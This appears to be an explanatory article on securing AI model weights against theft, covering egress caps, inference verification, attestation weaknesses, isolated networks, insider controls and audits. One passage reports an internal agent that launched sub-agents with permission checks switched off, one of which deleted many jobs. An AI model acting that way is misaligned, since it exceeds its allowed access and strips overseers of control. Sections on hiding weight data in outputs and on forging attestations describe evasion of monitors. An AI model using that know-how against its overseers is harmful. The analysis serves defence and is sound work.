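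One remedy is to shrink the traffic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a paper with two co-authors from Anthropic, reports that having a model rewrite its answers briefly and then compressing them reduced them to about 3 percent of their original size. If all traffic shrank that much, 1,000 GB a day would become 30 GB, and copying a terabyte at that rate would take 33 days. But the customer would receive a shorter answer than the model first wrote, and would need a small model at their end to decompress it.

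A simpler remedy is to separate customers' answers from all other traffic. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that other programs reach a model only through a narrow, hardened interface with defenses to detect or prevent theft. The company can then watch that one channel closely and cap all other traffic at a very low volume. Such a cap wouldn't prevent another kind of loss that the paper describes. Someone who sends a model enough questions may be able to work out part of its design, or train an imitation on its answers, without copying the file.

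Exceptions to a rate limit usually matter more than the published rate. Suppose a company limits 999 of its 1,000 outgoing connections to 10 kB per second and exempts the last one, which runs at 100 MB per second so that engineers can send new models to other data centers. The company can truthfully announce that its limit covers 99.9 percent of connections, but a terabyte can still leave through the exempt one in 2.8 hours. The other 999 together allow about 10 MB per second, or a terabyte in 28 hours, so a reader also needs to know whether a published rate applies to each connection or to all of them combined.

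Exceptions to a limit on transfer speed are often justified. On the day a company releases a model, the weights have to reach every data center that will run it, and at 1 MB per second each copy would take 11.6 days. The limit's effectiveness depends on how many fast routes exist, who can open them and how soon they are closed again.

Neither Anthropic's full report nor the announcement summarizing it gave a rate for the company's "preliminary" limits of 2025. Anthropic described the limits as more unusual and experimental than its other measures, most of which followed established practice. It said that setting them up had already helped by forcing it to learn how data was flowing out of its systems. That is believable, partly because it implies, unflatteringly, that Anthropic had understood those flows less well before. Anthropic also listed better measurements of how quickly it resolved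 exceptions to its controls among its next steps, so its own information about those exceptions was probably incomplete too.

The most useful single figure to disclose would be the largest amount of data that could leave in a day by all routes combined, including exceptions, as a percentage of the model's size. A company can truthfully say it has egress limits whether that figure is 1 percent, which gives it over three months to notice a theft before the whole model is copied, or 800 percent, which gives it three hours.

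### Checking what the servers send out

A volume cap can't tell an honest answer from one that contains stolen data. If an intruder took over the servers that write the answers, pieces of the weights could leave hidden in ordinary-looking text. Inference verification is meant to catch this. ("Inference" is the running of a finished model to produce answers.)

A language model writes one token at a time, calculating the probability of every possible next token and using a random number to pick one. A starting value called a seed determines the random numbers, so anyone who has the weights, the customer's request and the seed can repeat the calculation and see which token the server should have picked. In the 2025 design by Rinberg and colleagues, a separate, isolated server does this and raises an alarm if an answer differs too much from the expected one. Checking a text is typically three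 to ten times as fast as writing it, because the server can process all the tokens at once.

The comparison can't be exact, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. An intruder can hide data only within those small differences. On an open model with 30 billion parameters, the method left less than 0.5 percent of the traffic's capacity usable for theft. In the worked example, the time to steal a terabyte rose from about one day to more than 200 days.

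Those results come from models far smaller than the trillion-parameter one in the example. A company would also have to deal with false alarms. The paper's summary gives a false-alarm rate below 1 percent, and its introduction gives 0.01 percent. If the rate applies to each answer, a service that writes ten million answers a day would face up to 100,000 false alarms a day at the first rate and 1,000 at the second. Staff would soon ignore 100,000 alarms a day. A follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), uses statistical tests whose error rates hold however long the monitoring continues.

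The design also assumes that the checking server is honest. That server needs its own copy of the weights, which gives thieves another place to steal them from.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks whether outputs came from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, and the signatures had already exposed "one extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". This is a small piece of evidence of operating effectiveness, because it shows the signing system can detect at least one kind of fault in real traffic.

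Unlike verification, a signature shows only that nobody altered the tokens after a server signed them. If an intruder controls the server before signing, whatever it sends will have a valid signature. A company with only signatures could truthfully advertise "cryptographic integrity for all model outputs" and still have no protection against this kind of theft. Anthropic hasn't published what share of answers its prototype checks, how often it raises a false alarm or whether anyone has tried to get data past it. The decisive figure would be how much hidden data could pass each day without an alarm, across all answers, checked or unchecked.

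### Encryption while the model is running

Companies have long encrypted files on disks and in transit. To run a model, however, a computer has to work on the decrypted weights, and on an ordinary server anyone who controls the operating system can read them at that point. Confidential computing closes much of this gap by using hardware to shut out the rest of the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the protection works on a recent generation of AI chips. In a system meant to protect weights, the steps would run roughly as follows:

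1. The main processor creates a sealed-off virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the server's own operating system never holds.
2. As software loads into the virtual machine, the hardware computes a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed report is the remote attestation.
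4. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved programs. Only if both are right does it send the key that decrypts the weights.
5. The weights travel over encrypted links to the AI chips, which shield them from the rest of the server while they do the calculations.

A hacker who has taken over the server's operating system, or a cloud administrator logged in remotely, should then find nothing readable. The arrangement doesn't help if the approved program is faulty. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the version built into AMD's processors, warns that attestation proves which code was loaded, not whether the code is correct. A program with a security hole therefore still gets a genuine attestation every time it starts.

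The developer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has custody of the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* points out that in the cloud the same company usually runs the server's software and owns the building. The design is meant to protect against the company's software, but it relies on the company being trustworthy as the machine's custodian. This matters for Habryka's dispute with Anthropic over theft by a cloud company, because confidential computing is a serious obstacle to the company's remote administrators but offers no guarantee against a team that has the company's approval to open the machines.

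Outsiders can easily mistake a developer's research on confidential computing for evidence that the developer uses it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* lists the security of model weights as one of two main reasons to adopt the technique, but describes it as technology that the company is "researching and building". The accompanying paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), sets out design principles and risks. Customers cannot learn from either document whether the machines that run Claude today use confidential computing.

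Experts still considered this work unfinished in 2026. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Implementing confidential computing for weights and other key components ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. Three authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security assessments to AI developers. They disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

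A company could also use attestation and gain little security from it. It might collect attestations but send the decryption key even when one fails, perhaps so that a bad software update doesn't take the service offline. Or it might protect only its newest machines. A useful disclosure would give the share of machines holding the weights that can't obtain the key without a valid attestation.

Unlike most disclosures, the *Security Model* from Cohere, a developer that sells models to businesses, lists what its confidential service does not fully prevent. The list includes observation of the timing and size of messages, and attacks by someone with deep physical access to the hardware. Customers can compare it with their own concerns. Like Anthropic's admission about state attackers, the list is better evidence of honesty than of good security.

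### Public software logs and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Attestation normally convinces only the party that holds the list of approved programs. When a developer checks its own servers against its own list, outsiders must take its word about both the servers and the list. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, so that outsiders could check more of this themselves.

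Apple promised in June 2024 to publish the software images of every production version and to record each release in an "append-only" log, meaning that entries can't be changed or removed without detection (quoted in Willison 2024). Before a phone sends a request, it gets an attestation from the server and checks that the software's fingerprint is in the log. If it isn't, the phone doesn't send the data. Apple could still write a program that spied on users, but it would have to list the program publicly before any phone would send it data.

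Researchers then need a way to examine what is on the list. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, they can download each release, run it on a Mac in a "Virtual Research Environment", and read the source code of some important components. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

A researcher at the security company Sentry used that environment to find a real flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the flaw was in the software that sets up each server, and that an attacker could have used it to undermine the system's privacy guarantees. One check that could have stopped the attack was an empty function in the published source code, although its name suggested that it performed validation. Apple paid $150,000, the maximum it had advertised for exposing users' data from a privileged position on the network. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685*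 (2026), the entry in the public catalog of software flaws, records that Apple fixed the flaw in a numbered release.

This case is evidence both for and against relying on public verification. The servers could have produced valid attestations throughout, because they were running exactly the software Apple had published, including the flaw. Publication alone didn't make the software safe. But anyone could read the empty function, and an outsider with no special access found the problem, got paid and told the public. If a developer with a secret system had the same empty function, nobody outside would know, and the developer's description of the system would probably still mention the validation step.

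The machinery that Private Cloud Compute uses to protect users' data from Apple can also protect an AI developer's weights from thieves. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on LessWrong, notes that if weights are readable only inside the protected area, a thief has to break the same defenses that guard users' requests. The author gives about a 70 percent chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch such systems by mid-2027.

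A developer may not want to publish the software that runs its models, since the code could reveal valuable techniques. It could still publish the software's fingerprints and let an independent reviewer inspect the programs behind them. That would be weaker than Apple's arrangement, but it would stop the developer from quietly swapping in a different program after the review. Any such log is effective only if machines running unlisted software are refused and someone other than the developer can confirm it.

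### When someone can touch the machine

In October 2025 researchers showed how much these controls depend on the physical security of the data center. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the work, describes a device that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but the researchers built theirs for under $1,000 with secondhand parts and simple tools.

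Researchers extracted the secret key that a fully updated Intel server uses to attest that it is protected. With the key, they could forge attestations for machines with no protection at all. They also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer while their own workload ran unprotected. AMD's latest server processors were vulnerable to a related attack. Anyone who received these attestations would have had no sign that anything was wrong, which makes the result more serious than a leak from one machine.

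In its official response, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research doesn't change its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. That is consistent with what Intel had already told its customers, but a buyer who knew only the phrase "hardware-backed security" could easily have missed the exclusion, just as a reader of Anthropic's policy could miss the footnote on insiders. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption in current processors with a software update.

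How much this matters for model weights depends on who can reach the servers. Attackers have to install their device on the machine itself, so *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that closely guarded data centers are better protected. A remote thief cannot use a $1,000 device that has to be installed by hand. For a technician with a badge, or a cloud company that decides to steal from its tenant, the equipment is now within the budget RAND gives to a hobbyist, and the main remaining obstacle is the building's own security. Not all the weaknesses are physical. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports the extraction of a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors with software alone.

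Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept attestations only from particular processors known to be in secure places. Apple does something similar in its latest extension of Private Cloud Compute, which runs on Google's servers with Intel processors and Nvidia chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the system. Apple gave supply-chain tampering as the reason for the ledger, but it should also cause a forged report from an unlisted machine to fail. For the components that could do most damage, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so a forged report that depends on a single stolen Intel key should fail too.

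Apple announced the extension in June 2026 and said its protections would reach full strength gradually over a summer preview. The announcement is therefore poor evidence of which protections were in force on any given day. The later technical guide and the published software are better sources.

An AI developer could help readers judge its security by disclosing whether its key server accepts any genuine chip or only listed machines in known buildings. If it accepts any genuine chip, one stolen signing key may be enough to defeat the check.

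### Isolated networks and the SL5 draft

The other way to protect the weights from distant attackers is to keep them on a fully isolated, or "air-gapped", network. Such a network has no link to the internet, so an intruder abroad can't reach it and a stolen file can't be sent out electronically. This works only if no forgotten connection remains and the developer controls the people and devices going in and out.

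When a company calls a system "isolated", the word can mean a locked room with no outside cable or a section of an ordinary cloud account behind strict filters. Anthropic's isolation project allowed a few limited remote connections from the start, and any system that answers customers needs at least one. A complete list of the connections that cross the boundary, including those for maintenance and software updates, would make clear what the word means in a given case, and even the number of connections would help.

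The most detailed public plan for isolating weights is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose technical group includes security engineers from leading AI companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes one isolated network area inside another. The outer area has no connection to outside networks. It can connect several buildings by encrypted lines, each with at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic. The weights are kept inside this area in "Weight Enclaves", each of which is confined to one building and runs only software that the company has tested and signed.

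Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps how fast data can leave. The draft treats this cap as the last line of defense, which should make theft impractical even if monitoring fails completely. Staff who need to move more data than the cap allows carry it on encrypted drives. This shifts some of the risk from hackers to couriers, which is sensible if couriers are easier to watch.

Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose AI does most of its work internally, on AI research. Such a company has little customer traffic to allow for, so its cap can be much tighter than that of a business that serves the public. They state openly that this approach assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and that otherwise the company needs other controls. They also suggest ways to send less, such as removing the model's written reasoning from its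 answers before they leave.

The draft is detailed but doesn't yet give outsiders much to check. Each company sets its own maximum rate, based on the size of its models and the attackers it fears. The draft calls for tests of whether data can get out, but each company decides how often to run them. Two companies could both say they follow the draft even if one's cap were a thousand times looser than the other's. The acknowledgments list senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that this doesn't imply endorsement. Contributing to the standard isn't evidence that a company meets it.

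Some of the necessary equipment isn't on the market. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can protect the weights without relying on the main processor. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection still depends on that processor, and commercial makers don't aim to protect against physical attacks. New security features take years to design into a chip, so AI companies have to ask for them long before they need them. The draft also leaves large questions open, including whether a company can train a model across several distant sites under these rules.

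The task force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, with companies able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. This takes advance preparation because shielded buildings, specialized hardware and trained staff can't be added at short notice. If AI can automate research by early 2027, which Anthropic considers plausible, the models that most need this protection will exist for a year or more before it is available.

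The long lead times give outsiders an unusual chance to check a company's claims. A company can rewrite a policy in an afternoon, but a shielded data center takes much longer to build, and its construction leaves behind permits, contracts and job advertisements. If a company says it will reach SL5 by a certain year, the date it started building and ordering hardware is better evidence than the promise. A company that can't give a start date will probably miss its target.

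## Controls against insiders

Isolating model weights from the internet doesn't protect them from the people who work on them. Defenses at the edge of a network mostly check whether someone has permission to enter, and an engineer who maintains the servers does. The login looks the same whether the engineer plans to fix a fault or copy the weights. Controls against insiders therefore have to restrict what people can do once they have access, or record what they do so that someone else notices misuse.

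A control that works on one kind of insider may not work on another. Careless employees open infected attachments or leave passwords in shared code, but they aren't trying to evade controls, so simple automatic blocks work well on them. Malicious employees know the controls and look for a way past them. Coerced employees, such as an engineer blackmailed by a gang, may have spotless records, and the threat of dismissal hardly deters them because they fear something worse. Insiders at suppliers, such as contractors or cloud companies, are hired under rules the developer didn't write and may not appear in the developer's staff figures. An advertised "insider threat program" may cover only some of these people. Anthropic's policy, for example, left out the engineers with access to the systems that hold the weights.

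### Two-party authorization, from request to expiry

Under two-party authorization, an employee who has a security key and a good reason still can't access the model weights until a second person approves. In the system Anthropic described in May 2025, the approver decides on each request when it is made, so nobody can collect approvals in advance. Once granted, access expires automatically after a limited period.

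A time limit on access to the weights matters as much as the approval requirement, because it means a hacker who takes over an engineer's account usually can't open them.

A hypothetical example shows how much requiring a second person can reduce the risk of theft. Suppose that 100 people can reach the weights, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal them in a given year. If one person can act alone, the chance that the group includes someone willing is about 9.5 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). If theft takes two people, the chance that the group includes two willing people is about 0.5 percent, and they still have to find each other. This calculation assumes that people become willing independently, which is false if a gang coerces two engineers at once or a manager recruits a subordinate.

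In two-party authorization, the second person approves access but not everything that happens afterwards. An engineer given an hour's access to fix a fault could spend it copying the weights. At an outgoing rate of 100 MB per second, the engineer could copy 360 GB in that hour, more than a third of a one-terabyte model, but at 10 kB per second only 36 MB, which is useless to a thief. Two-party authorization therefore depends on the egress limit, or on software that lets engineers work with the weights without being able to copy them. Anthropic's 2025 description doesn't specify how long a permission lasts or whether the approver has to come from a different team.

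### How the second approval wears away

An approver may receive thirty requests a day from familiar colleagues, nearly all of them legitimate. Checking each one takes time, and refusing one annoys a coworker. After a few months, the approver may approve them without reading. In the example above, approvers who catch 80 percent of dishonest requests cut the 9.5 percent risk to about 2 percent, while approvers who catch 10 percent cut it only to 8.6 percent. An outsider would see the same two-party rule at both companies.

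No AI developer has published figures on this, but Anthropic has reported a similar lapse in another area. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flag faulty training environments, the practice tasks from which the company's models learn. In some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Those reviewers had an explicit warning, which someone approving an access request usually lacks.

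Outsiders can ask what share of requests approvers refuse or send back. If approvers refused none of 10,000 requests, they probably weren't reading them, although staff may have made only reasonable requests. A company can find out which by planting requests that should be refused, such as one whose reason doesn't match the person's job, and counting how many are approved. Outsiders would learn a lot about the control from the result, and it would give a thief little practical help.

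Standing exceptions also weaken the rule. A program that copies a new model to hundreds of servers overnight can't wait for someone to approve each step, so developers tend to give such programs permanent access. Anyone who takes control of the program then has that access too. Engineers on call may also have an emergency override, because a service can fail when every approver is asleep.

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that fewer people and automated programs had permanent access to the systems that hold its weights or its customers' data. This is a sensible step, but the company gave no numbers, so the count could have fallen from 400 to 390 or to 4. Some of this access may also have been only to customer data. Still, the announcement suggests that two-party approval had not replaced permanent access everywhere in the year after Anthropic described it.

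Software enforces the two-person rule, so an administrator who can turn off the check, or create a second account and use it to approve their own requests, doesn't need an accomplice. Anthropic partly addressed this in 2025. For code connected with the weights and with security systems, it required extra reviews of "some changes", a cryptographic signature on every change, and a designated team for critical parts. It also used Claude to help review routine changes so that engineers wouldn't slow down. A good test of such arrangements is whether changing the rule takes at least as many people as approving a request under it. Anthropic's disclosure doesn't settle this, because it doesn't specify which changes get extra reviews.

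A chief executive may be able to order both the employee and the approver to cooperate, and the system would then record a valid approval. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the CEO. This recommendation does not describe the protections Anthropic has in place.

Anthropic's own two-party control may have a complication. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed ten controls and attached a redacted note to only one, the two-party approval. In August, the company redacted caveats for six of the ten without identifying which six. The February note gives readers some reason to suspect that two-party approval was among them. That note may describe an exception, or just a detail that would help an attacker.

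### Fewer people and fewer programs

Least privilege means giving people only the access their jobs require. In the invented example, cutting the number of people who can reach the weights from 100 to 10 lowers the chance that the group contains a thief from 9.5 percent to 1 percent, even without a second approver. This makes the number of people who can read the weights one of the most useful figures a developer could publish. The figure should include contractors, cloud staff and anyone who controls an automated account with access, and it should separate people who can copy the weights from those who can only send questions to the model.

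Unless a developer discloses how many people can read its model weights, it can easily claim to follow the principle of least privilege without restricting access much. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it used "role-based access with least privilege", meaning that a person's job determines what they can open. A company with a thousand engineers could give them all the role of "engineer", let that role read the weights, and describe its system in the same words.

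An allowlist applies the same idea to software. Staff laptops run only approved programs, so an infected attachment doesn't start even if someone opens it. In 2025 Anthropic claimed only that its allowlist, together with other software, blocked "less sophisticated malware". An allowlist mainly protects against carelessness. A dishonest employee can still upload a file with a web browser, which is bound to be on the list.

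Allowlists are hard to apply to programmers because their work requires running new code. If the list includes a general tool for running scripts, any script can run through it. The company might also set the allowlist to report unapproved programs instead of blocking them, either during a trial period or permanently for engineers who complain. A useful disclosure would give the percentage of staff devices on which the allowlist blocks unapproved programs, with a separate figure for people who have access to the weights.

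### Linwei Ding and the unread logs

The best-documented theft by an insider at an AI developer involved documents rather than weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than two thousand pages about the supercomputers on which the company trains and runs its large models. They covered its custom chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors and press reports give the following sequence:

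| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Ding uploads the files to a personal account |
| June 2022 | He discusses becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up |
| October 29, 2022 to March 25, 2023 | He is in China, where he meets investors |
| By May 30, 2023 | He has founded his own AI company in China |
| November 2023 | He presents it at an investor conference in Beijing |
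| December 4, 6 and 8, 2023 | A colleague scans his badge at a Google office in the US while he is in China |
| December 2023 | He downloads the files to his own computer, less than two weeks before resigning |
| December 26, 2023 | He resigns |
| December 29, 2023 | Google learns of the Beijing presentation and investigates |

The indictment published by the Justice Department lists many security controls at Google, including guards, cameras, badge readers, two-factor logins and checks on every device that joined the network. Data-loss prevention software, which watches for sensitive files leaving the company, monitored and logged certain transfers. Google also logged employees' transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Prosecutors had a reason to list these controls, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. The list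 is evidence that Google tried to protect its secrets, but it doesn't show that the controls worked.

The theft went unnoticed for about 19 months after the first upload. The Wire China reported that Google then received a tip about Ding's activities in Beijing, and investigators found from his work laptop's activity logs that he had uploaded hundreds of files. Google had been recording the evidence but hadn't acted on it, and a developer with the same weakness could truthfully say that it logs file transfers.

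Google may also have missed an earlier chance to stop Ding. Cyberhaven, which has an interest in the story because it sells software to prevent such leaks, reports that a Google investigator questioned him without knowing that he was running a company in China. He kept his access for another 20 days. Cyberhaven adds that Google allowed staff to upload files from company devices to outside storage, so his uploads may not have looked unusual.

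The badge scans suggest that records of two-party authorization can mislead too. Google's door logs would have placed Ding in an American office on three days when he was in China, and security staff discovered the deception only when they looked at camera footage. According to the indictment, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*, the colleague who scanned the badge said Ding had asked for the favor. Two-party authorization depends on colleagues like this one, and someone who will scan a friend's badge without asking many questions may well approve a friend's request for access.

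TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* quotes Google as saying after the arrest that it had "strict safeguards to prevent the theft of our confidential commercial information", but a company with useless safeguards could say the same.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft counts stood, each with a maximum of ten years in prison. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to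 US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The actual sentence would deter an engineer considering a similar theft much less than the maximum would.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". This makes the 19 months more worrying. Ding pitched his company to investors in public, and a thief who kept quiet might never have prompted a tip. Court cases disproportionately involve insiders who made mistakes, so they probably make companies look better at catching thieves than they are.

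Ding's case is weaker evidence of how hard it would be to take weights. If each page took up 100 kB, two thousand pages would come to 200 MB, which could be transferred out in under six hours even at the strictest rate discussed above, 10 kB per second. A terabyte would take over three years at that rate. A rate limit designed around the size of the weights therefore won't stop the theft of documents that explain how to build a model, so those documents need their own protection.

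### What the logs cover and how fast access ends

A company that says only "We log all access to model weights" has not disclosed whether anyone looks at the logs. A useful disclosure would give the share of access that the company records and the share that a person or program then examines. It would also give the usual delay before an alarm, since delay was the problem in Ding's case.

Anthropic has disclosed some figures of this kind for its monitoring of how its models behave inside the company. The monitoring is designed to detect misbehaving AI rather than dishonest staff, but it covers some of the same activity. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one of the two monitors examined 25 percent of the consequential actions taken by common coding agents (models that carry out coding tasks with some independence). It examined only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic in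 which models could use software tools, and 0.02 percent of the rest. If the sampling is random, the monitor has a 94 percent chance of examining at least one of ten actions at the 25 percent rate, and an 18 percent chance of examining at least one of a hundred exchanges at the 0.2 percent rate.

One Anthropic employee's use of AI was neither logged nor automatically monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared, but a deliberate thief would have avoided deleting anything. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this without a record. The employee apparently meant no harm, and new blocks would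 probably prevent a repeat.

Exemptions from monitoring can apply to the people who handle sensitive material. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic mentioned "a fairly small minority of employees who opted out" of monitoring of its coding tool. Some opted out because they worked with user data, whose privacy the monitor couldn't yet protect. That is a legitimate reason, but an outsider would want to know how many of these employees could also access the model weights.

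When employees leave, the company has to cancel their access and change any passwords they know for automated accounts. The figure to ask for is the time between the decision that an employee will leave and the end of their last working access. Anthropic's rule that powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour should help, because a session left open after the account is cancelled will soon expire. But fast cancellation after a resignation wouldn't have stopped Ding, who had downloaded the files before he resigned. A careful company also reviews what a departing employee copied in the previous months, and restricts access as soon as it has serious grounds for suspicion.

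### Contractors and the stolen API key

Vetting means checking people's backgrounds before giving them access. It can keep out applicants with a known history of theft or false identities, but it can't predict what an honest recruit will do later. A check at hiring would have found nothing on Ding. Reuters reports that he joined Google in May 2019 and, according to prosecutors, began stealing three years later, when a start-up was trying to recruit him.

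A developer may also vet its own staff carefully but leave its suppliers to vet theirs. Anthropic pays outside companies to supply people who chat with its models and rate the answers for training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people could chat with the models this way between May 2025 and April 2026, and that the suppliers, not Anthropic, had vetted them. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic admitted that many suppliers couldn't have screened out even people seeking help with known types of chemical or biological weapons, and thought such a person could probably have got a job at one of them.

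During those eleven months, the filters that block help with biological weapons weren't running on the contractors' conversations. The setting that turned them off also stopped the system from recording which conversations they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. An outsider could have read a true statement about vetted employees at any time in that period, while tens of thousands of other people had unfiltered access.

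A few contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a secret code that lets a program send requests to a model, and used it for purposes outside their assigned work. This route to the models was open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters for biological weapons. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, contained the problem within 90 minutes, and closed the route the same day.

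The contractors didn't take the weights. They used the models through an API key, which doesn't let its holder copy the weights. Anthropic could end their access by canceling the key, but that wouldn't have worked if they had stolen a copy of the weights. Two-party authorization for the weights didn't help in this case because nobody asked for access to them.

The statement that "no model weights were accessed" is therefore accurate about theft but incomplete about insider misuse. Two weeks with an unfiltered model could be enough to do harm, depending on what the contractors asked it, which The Next Web doesn't report. Anthropic's 90-minute response is good evidence that it can act quickly once it knows about a problem, but no evidence that it can discover one, since the access had lasted for weeks and the warning came from outside. To judge the risk from suppliers, a reader would need to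 know how many of their workers can use each model, how many passed checks set by the developer, and how many can use a version without the usual filters.

### What training figures measure

Companies often report how many employees have completed security training, but this only measures attendance. To find out whether a course works, a company could choose half its staff at random to take it, send everyone fake phishing emails (messages designed to trick people into revealing passwords), and compare how many in each half fall for them. If 10 percent of each half fall for them, the course had no measurable effect, even if everyone assigned to it completed it.

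A real improvement may also be too small to matter. Suppose training cuts the share of people who fall for a given phishing email from 4 percent to 2 percent. At a company with 1,000 employees, an attacker who writes to all of them still gets about 20 victims and may need only one. The security keys that Anthropic requires are a better defense because they respond only to the real website's address. An employee who falls for a fake login page can give away a password, but the key won't complete the attacker's login. The share of accounts that can't log in without such a key is therefore more informative than the share of staff who have taken the training.

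### The costs of watching staff

Strict controls take up researchers' time. If a team makes thirty requests a day and each takes twenty minutes to approve, its members together spend ten hours a day waiting. Larger changes disrupt more work. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features during the security effort it began in April 2026. A company in a close race with competitors will be tempted to do less on security.

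Delays in getting access can also make security worse. Researchers who can't use a model when they need it may ask for permanent exceptions, share an account or keep a second copy somewhere convenient, and each of these gives a thief another way to steal the model. A slightly looser rule that everyone follows can be safer than a strict one that half the staff work around. This is another reason to ask about exceptions as well as the rule.

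Monitoring may also discourage whistleblowers. An employer can use the same records that identify a thief to find out who opened a suppressed safety report shortly before a journalist asked about it. Legal protection doesn't help much if employees expect their employer to identify them and find another reason to dismiss them.

This objection is much weaker for the weights than for documents and messages. Nobody needs the weights to show that a company lied about its safety tests, so a developer can record every access to them without inhibiting such disclosures. But an employee exposing wrongdoing might copy a few hundred pages, just as Ding did, and software that looks only at file transfers can't tell the two apart. A developer can reduce the conflict by limiting who may search the records of staff activity, requiring a second person to approve each search, and giving employees a way to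 report concerns without being monitored by managers or the security team.

Fear of speaking up would also weaken security. Google investigated Ding after a tip, and Anthropic learned about the stolen API key the same way. In both cases the company's own monitoring had not detected the problem in time, and the company depended on someone being willing to speak up.

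## Certificates and compliance audits

An outsider can't see how often a developer's staff refuse access requests or read the logs, but a hired auditor can check some of the records. Developers therefore offer certificates and audit reports as independent evidence. In its 2025 account of how it protects its model weights, Anthropic cited four: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and CSA STAR Level 2. It didn't specify which systems they covered. None of the four is a standard for protecting model weights. Customers usually ask for them to find out whether a supplier will protect their data.

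### How a SOC 2 examination works

In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm reports on a company's controls under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Most companies show the report only to customers and business partners, but anyone can read METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025), which covers the platform the nonprofit uses to test AI models. OneTrust's *SOC 2 Report for Certification Automation*, also public, covers software that helps other companies prepare for audits.

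The company under examination does much of the work itself:

1. Its managers describe the system and draw a boundary around it.
2. They choose which of five categories the auditor will consider: security, availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. METR chose only security, and OneTrust chose the first three.
3. They identify the risks and list the controls that should meet the AICPA's criteria for those categories.
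4. They sign a statement that the description is accurate and the controls are adequate.
5. The auditor gathers evidence and gives an opinion on whether they are right "in all material respects".

The auditor can object if the controls that managers list don't meet the criteria, but managers decide what the examination covers. METR left out its developers' sandboxes (separate areas for trying things out), any accounts outside its live service, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose computers run the platform. The auditor assumed, without checking, that AWS guarded its buildings and destroyed old equipment properly.

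OneTrust's auditor made the same kind of assumption about the company's cloud host. This practice is common and open, and both organizations review AWS's own audit reports every year. But for an AI developer that keeps its weights in other companies' data centers, the assumption leaves open whether a data center's owner could steal the weights, which is what Habryka and Anthropic argued about.

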